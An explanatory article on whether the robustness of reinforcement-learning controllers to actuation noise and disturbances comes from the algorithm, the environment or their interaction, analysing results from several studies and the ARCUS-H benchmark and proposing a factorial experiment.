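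Adversarial training gave a worse trade-off between robustness and undisturbed error. With an adversary strength of 0.5, RARL, whose adversary pushes on the pole, reduced the error under taps of up to 1 newton from PPO's 20.1 to 8.1, but its undisturbed error was 3.0, compared with PPO's 0.2. RAP, which trained against action disturbances, had an undisturbed error close to PPO's at every adversary strength. Under strong action noise, PPO's error was 0.26, while RAP's was 0.80, 0.26, 1.58 and 0.27 as the adversary's strength increased, with no consistent trend.

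Even domain randomisation worked better in some settings than in others. On the simulated drone, PPO trained with varied physics stopped improving at a higher error than ordinary PPO. Under disturbance, it had no obvious advantage except on drones that were lighter than normal.

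## Does robustness come from the algorithm or from the environment?

When PPO loses less performance than TD3 on one robot, the result could reflect the algorithms, the robot or the pairing of the two. Telling these apart requires testing several algorithms on each of several tasks. An *algorithm effect* is one algorithm's average advantage across all the tasks. An *environment effect* means that every algorithm tends to lose more on one task than on another. An *interaction* means that the difference between algorithms changes with the task. For example, if PPO retains 20 points more than TD3 on one robot and 20 fewer on another, neither algorithm is more robust in general.

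### Splitting up six results

The retention figures for random action noise that Nie and colleagues measured on three robots form a small grid.

| | Ant | Walker2D | Hopper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 82.0% | 99.1% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| TD3 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 68.0% | 88.5% |
| Average | 90.1% | 99.2% | 79.8% | 89.7% |

PPO's average is 2.4 points above TD3's, and so 1.2 points above the overall average of 89.7%. Ant's average is 0.4 points above the overall average. Without an interaction, PPO on Ant should retain 89.7 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 91.3%. It retains 82.0%, so the interaction there is −9.3 points. If we repeat this for all six algorithm-environment pairs and sum the squares of each effect, the algorithm accounts for about 1% of the variation, the environment for 48% and the interaction for 51%.

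With only one figure for each combination of algorithm and environment, the measured interaction also includes random variation. PPO trails TD3 by 16 points on Ant and leads it by 24 on Hopper, a swing of 40 points. If the clean and noisy returns varied independently, the standard error of that swing would be about 30 points. The true error is probably smaller, because both returns come from the same networks, but the reversal is far from certain.

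Both algorithms were tested with the same amount of noise on each robot, but the noise limit was 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on the other two robots, so each of Ant's joints received only 56% as much noise variance. If losses grow in proportion to variance, noise of 0.2 would lower retention on Ant to about 68% for PPO and 97% for TD3. TD3 would then have the higher average retention, 88% against 86%, so which algorithm appears more robust depends on the noise limit chosen for Ant.

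The two algorithms also trained for different numbers of steps. Nie and colleagues write in their text that PPO trained for 2 million steps on most tasks, which fits their training times. TD3 trained for 1 million.

Under the steady torque errors that Ayabe and colleagues tested, both differences reversed. PPO kept more of its performance than TD3 on Ant and less on Hopper. PPO's poor robustness on Ant may therefore be specific to one kind of disturbance or one implementation.

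### Winners that change with the system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* compares DDPG, TD3, PPO and a planning method on four systems, using the same form of cost function for each. One measure is the total change in the command over a test, since rapid changes wear out motors. When two masses joined by a spring had to move to a new position, TD3's total change was 10.9, about half of DDPG's 21.3 and PPO's 22.4. When an underwater vehicle had to change its heading, TD3 had the highest total, 65.5, and PPO the lowest, 11.1.

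The ranking of algorithms by stability margin also changes with the environment. The *gain margin* is the factor by which every command can grow before the system becomes unstable. TD3 had the largest gain margin on the spring (about 1.4). PPO had the largest on the underwater vehicle (about 2.4, against 1.4 for TD3), in a test with a limited rudder and several other disturbances. The measure comes from linear control theory, so it is only approximate for a neural network.

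PPO's good result with the limited rudder is only weak evidence of robustness to saturation, because the limit was 20 degrees and PPO never commanded more than 8.6. DDPG reached the limit, and TD3 came within half a degree of it. PPO had learned a gentler policy, and its tracking error was larger as a result (4.57, against 3.74 for TD3).

On the fourth system, a small drone that had to follow changes of altitude, the algorithms ranked differently in simulation and on hardware. In simulation, PPO's squared error was 2.32, about twice that of DDPG (1.18) and TD3 (1.20). On hardware, the squared error was 1.80 for TD3, 2.00 for PPO and 2.06 for DDPG. The paper concludes that the three algorithms would perform comparably with enough tuning. If so, some of these differences come from how the algorithms were tuned.

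*Single agent robust deep reinforcement learning for bus fleet control* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) reports a much larger gap. Its policies decide how long each bus should wait at a stop so that buses don't bunch. The disturbance is random variation in road speed, with a standard deviation of 1, 1.5 or 2 metres per second. SAC did far better than TD3 and DDPG at every level, which the paper attributes to SAC's entropy bonus.

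The table shows scores, in thousands, for policies that trained at the lowest noise level with the paper's full set of inputs.

| Algorithm | Noise 1.0 | Noise 2.0 | Points lost | Increase in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | −369 | −623 | 254 | 69% |
| TD3 | −714 | −1245 | 531 | 74% |
| DDPG | −715 | −1251 | 537 | 75% |

SAC lost half as many points as the others, but its penalty grew by nearly the same proportion. Buses with no control scored about −980, and at the middle noise level 17 of the 18 TD3 and DDPG configurations scored between −952 and −1003. These policies had apparently learned almost nothing, so the experiment can't show how well a competent TD3 policy withstands noise. The eighteenth configuration was a TD3 policy that did learn, and its penalty grew by only 59% between the lowest and highest noise. SAC clearly learned this task better with the chosen settings, but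 that doesn't show that it is more robust to noise.

*Model-free reinforcement learning with noisy actions for automated experimental control in optics* (Richtmann, Schmiesing and colleagues, 2024) trained policies in an optics laboratory with real motor errors. The policies learned to steer a laser beam into an optical fibre using four motors that tilt two mirrors. The motors had slack and sometimes skipped steps, so a command to return to an earlier position missed by an unpredictable amount. The policies received the light power and their own recent actions as input, but not the motor positions.

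In a simulation without motor noise, SAC nearly always slightly outperformed TD3, and PPO was among the worst. SAC also outperformed TQC, a relative of SAC that discards the highest of its critics' return estimates, especially when the target power was high. On the real machine, SAC improved faster at first, but TQC was slightly ahead later. Motor noise may have caused this reversal, but each algorithm had only two runs on the machine, and the simulation simplified much besides the motors. Both algorithms also learned with the noise present, so the result concerns training under disturbance. Learning was still possible with these motors. After nearly four days, a TQC policy could reliably get 90% of the light into the fibre, compared with the human experimenter's best of 92%.

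### Tasks that supply their own stability

Some systems return to their course without any correction. In the one-number system, errors grew by 20% per step, and the gentle policy's penalty under noise was four times the firm policy's. Suppose errors instead shrink by 20% per step when nothing is done:

next x = 0.8x + u + ξ

The firm policy, u = −0.7x, now multiplies x by 0.1, and its penalty per step is 1.01σ². The gentle policy, u = −0.3x, multiplies x by 0.5, and its penalty is 1.33σ². The gentle policy's penalty is now about a third larger than the firm policy's, rather than four times as large, although neither policy has changed. A policy that does nothing has a penalty of 2.78σ², while in the original system its errors would grow without limit.

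To see how much stability the standard walking tasks supply, one can take the observations away. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, did this with a controller that moves each joint along a fixed wave:

target angle = a sin(θ + φ) + b

Here a is the size of the swing, b is its centre, φ is the joint's timing relative to the other joints, and θ is a phase that advances with time, at a separate speed for each half of the cycle. An evolutionary search set these few numbers by testing candidates and keeping those with high returns. The controller receives no information about whether the robot is upright, tilting or falling.

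The next table gives mean returns over ten seeds. Training lasted a million steps, except in the last column, where the search ran for three million. Swimmer is a jointed body that moves through fluid.

| Task | SAC | PPO | Fixed waves | Fixed waves, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4514 | 796 | 1235 | 2130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10538 | 1770 | 2400 | 4003 |
| Hopper | 4039 | 1817 | 1241 | 2056 |
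| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2D | 3192 | 1817 | 1508 | 2500 |

PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2D are identical down to the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.

A return of 1,241 on Hopper is weak evidence of stability, because a robot can collect about 1,000 just by staying upright for a whole episode. The return of 2,500 on Walker2D is stronger evidence, because at least 1,500 of those points must come from moving forward, which the robot does on two legs without sensing its balance. When a policy walks this way, much of its stability comes from the robot's body and the ground.

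However, the system does have some feedback. A simple inner controller measures each joint's angle and applies torque to move it to its target, so it would partly correct a disturbed torque. But the waves can't help the robot recover from a stumble. Raffin and colleagues applied random pushes of 5 newtons, about 50 per episode, which lowered the fixed controller's performance. They didn't test torque noise or weak motors.

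They did test faulty sensors, with noise or false values in the first of the robot's observations. This can't affect the fixed controller. SAC's performance fell rapidly, and PPO's fell less. But when SAC trained with noise on that one sensor, it learned to ignore the sensor and did well. The task evidently didn't require the sensor, so SAC was fragile because it relied on an input it didn't need. The environment allowed a robust policy, but ordinary SAC training failed to find it, so neither "the algorithm" nor "the environment" is a good answer on its own.

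Raffin and colleagues also transferred both controllers to a cat-sized robot with springs in its legs. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, while the fixed waves' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that the real motors could not follow, whereas the fixed waves are smooth by construction. Here the form of the policy, a third possible source of robustness, mattered more than clean performance.

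### A million episodes

*ARCUS-H* is the broadest attempt to compare algorithms and environments under disturbance. Its first version, from March 2026, tested seven algorithms on nine environments. A larger release has since replaced it and covers eight algorithms, twelve environments and eight disturbance schedules.

The release's stated total is 979,200 episodes, twice the number accounted for by its 51 combinations of environment and algorithm, with ten seeds, eight schedules and 120 episodes each. An option called "both" in the published command suggests that each test ran in two modes, which would explain the difference. Extra episodes make the figure for each policy more precise, but the release still covers only twelve environments, a small sample for conclusions about environments in general.

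The main finding is still that clean return is only weakly related to stability. In the first version, return had a correlation of +0.14 with the rate of "collapse", so policies with higher returns collapsed slightly more often. In the later release, return has a correlation of +0.24 with the stability score, so policies with higher returns are slightly more stable.

The evidence for the second correlation is also weaker than its published p-value of 0.00011 suggests. That p-value treats all 255 observations as independent, but they consist of five observations for each of 51 combinations. With 51 independent observations, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.09. The announcement states that return explains 3.7% of the variance in stability, but then gives an R² of 0.057, which is 5.7%. The release's abstract gives the second figure.

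Even an exact correlation would not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the environment, because it pools results across both. Suppose the algorithm with the higher return is also the more stable one on every task, but the tasks with high normalised returns are fragile. The pooled correlation could then be zero, even though choosing the algorithm with the higher return would always give the more stable one.

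#### Differences between environments

The first version reports collapse rates of 66% to 84% on simulated robots and 33% to 69% on classic control tasks such as cart-pole. This gap does not establish a large environment effect, because only two of the nine environments were robots and the disturbances differed between the two groups. *ARCUS-H* reduces a robot's action authority by shrinking its continuous commands. For policies that choose between a few discrete actions, it sometimes substitutes a default action instead, and the two disturbances are not matched for severity.

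The algorithms also differ between the groups. SAC, TD3 and DDPG need continuous actions, while DQN, also in the benchmark, needs discrete ones. This is one reason the later release fills only 51 of the 96 cells in its grid. An algorithm tested only on robots will seem fragile if robots are the harder test.

In the Atari tests with noisy images, policies with the same type of network collapsed at a rate of 13% on Space Invaders and 42% on Pong. The developer attributes this difference to what the networks learned to represent, but the announcement describes no measurement of those representations. In the first version, each chosen action also lasted four frames during training but only one in the Atari tests. Even without any disturbance, the recent frames in the policy's input therefore covered a much shorter stretch of play than in training. The developer agreed that this changed the task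 and promised to correct it.

#### What counts as a collapse

The stability score combines five measures. In the first version they are called competence, coherence, continuity, integrity and meaning; the later release uses more technical names, such as policy consistency and action entropy divergence. An episode counts as a collapse if its score falls below a threshold. The program sets this threshold for each run from the undisturbed episodes, so that about 5% of them would be wrongly counted as collapses. The actual rate was 2.0% in the first version and about 6.1% in the later one.

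Such a threshold penalises policies whose scores vary little. Suppose two policies both average 0.90 without disturbance, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.10. Their 5% thresholds are then about 0.88 and 0.74. If a disturbance lowers both averages to 0.85 and leaves the spread unchanged, the first policy collapses in nearly every episode and the second in about 13%. This may partly explain why well-trained robot policies appear so fragile in the benchmark.

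A composite score can also count a good response as a bad one. When a motor loses half its strength, the best response may be to double the command, but a measure of how far actions depart from normal would record that as instability. Distance walked and time until a fall would be easier to interpret.

The developer had agreed to report reward inversion separately, but the later announcement still includes reward corruption in its figures on policy behaviour.

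The announcement's most quoted comparison between algorithms is of their collapse rates under noisy observations, which were 92.5% for SAC and 61.0% for TD3. It calls the cause "clear", saying that SAC's entropy bonus makes it sensitive while TD3's target noise protects it. But the two algorithms differ in both respects and in how they explore, and no test in the announcement changes the entropy bonus or the target noise alone. The gap, measured over ten seeds, deserves a follow-up, and retraining SAC at several entropy temperatures would be a simple one.

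### Other things that can look like robustness

Clean return is the most common confound, and it varies widely between studies of the same algorithm. On Ant, PPO scored 796 in Raffin and colleagues' experiments, 2,964 in Nie and colleagues' and 5,698 in Ayabe and colleagues'. The studies used different code, settings, training lengths and perhaps simulator versions. A policy that hardly moves may be hard to disturb, so comparing retention across the three studies would partly compare how well the policies had learned the task.

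Tuning can unintentionally favour one side of a comparison, as it may have done when Nie and colleagues retrained the older adversarial methods. Researchers can reduce this bias by giving each algorithm the same tuning effort, for example 50 trial configurations on every task. Using the same settings for every algorithm would not solve the problem, since a learning rate that suits SAC may be far too low for TD3.

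Rules that end an episode after a fall turn a brief stumble into a large loss of return. On Hopper, TD3's mean return under noise is 2,145, with a standard error of 561. If that error was computed from ten training runs, the standard deviation across runs was almost 1,800, nearly as large as the mean. Some policies probably kept hopping while others fell early, in which case the average retention of 68% is not typical of either group.

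Penalties for large actions discourage extreme commands during training, which leaves torque in reserve for a weak motor. During a test, they can also make noise reduce the reward even if the robot's movement doesn't change. The usual version of Ant subtracts half the sum of the squared torques at each step. Noise with a variance of 0.0075 on eight joints adds about 0.03 to that penalty per step, or 30 points over 1,000 steps. This could account for nearly a third of the 101 points TD3 lost on Ant, and about 6% of the 535 points PPO lost.

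Averages over seeds can also mislead because there are two ways to average retention. Suppose one training run's policy scores 4,000 with or without noise, and another's falls from 1,000 to zero. Dividing the average noisy return by the average clean return gives a retention of 80%, but averaging the two policies' own retentions gives 50%. The first method gives more weight to policies with higher clean returns. A study should state which figure it reports, and preferably show every run.

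### An experiment that could separate the causes

A fair test would fill the whole grid. It could train PPO, SAC and TD3 on twelve tasks with continuous actions, using two independent implementations of each algorithm and 20 seeds. That makes 1,440 training runs, a tenth of the number in Hollenstein and colleagues' study of exploration noise. The retention of each trained policy could then be split up as

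R = μ + A + E + I + C + S

where μ is the overall average, A the algorithm effect, E the environment effect, I their interaction, C the difference between implementations on a given task, and S the variation between seeds. With only one implementation per algorithm, A and C would be impossible to tell apart.

The number of tasks matters more than the number of seeds for the general question. In Nie and colleagues' results, PPO's advantage over TD3 is −16, 0 and +24 points on the three robots. If those robots were a random sample of tasks, the 95% interval for the average advantage would be 2 ± 50 points. More seeds would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the spread is between robots. Twelve tasks with the same spread would reduce the margin to about 13 points, so even a twelve-task experiment could detect only a fairly large algorithm effect.

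The tasks should differ in ways that might affect robustness. For example, some should end after a fall and others should continue. Running the fixed-wave controller on each walking task would show how much stability the robot's body provides. The experimenters could also alter a single robot's task by removing the fall rule, removing the torque penalty, or adding friction to the joints, then retrain all three algorithms. If TD3's disadvantage on Hopper vanished when episodes continued after a fall, the likely cause would be the fall rule rather than the way TD3 controls a leg.

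Each algorithm needs the same amount of tuning for clean return, on seeds not used in the final test. Saving policies throughout training would allow comparisons at equal clean return, for example between a PPO and a TD3 policy that both score 3,000 on Hopper. Stopping the better learner early might itself affect its robustness, so results for the fully trained policies should be reported too.

Tests should use the same ranges of actuation noise, motor weakness and constant torque error for every policy, and should run stochastic policies both with and without action sampling. Because one noise level can't be equally severe for every robot, curves showing performance across noise levels are more useful than results at a single level. The results should include distance and time until a fall as well as return.

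If one algorithm loses less return under perturbation on most tasks, in both implementations and at equal clean return, it has a real advantage. Finding the cause requires changing one feature at a time, such as SAC's temperature, TD3's target noise or PPO's clipping range. If removing target noise made TD3 lose more on nearly every task, that would be evidence that the robustness comes from the algorithm, specifically from target noise. If removing it increased the loss only on robots that fall easily, the protection would depend on both the algorithm and the environment.
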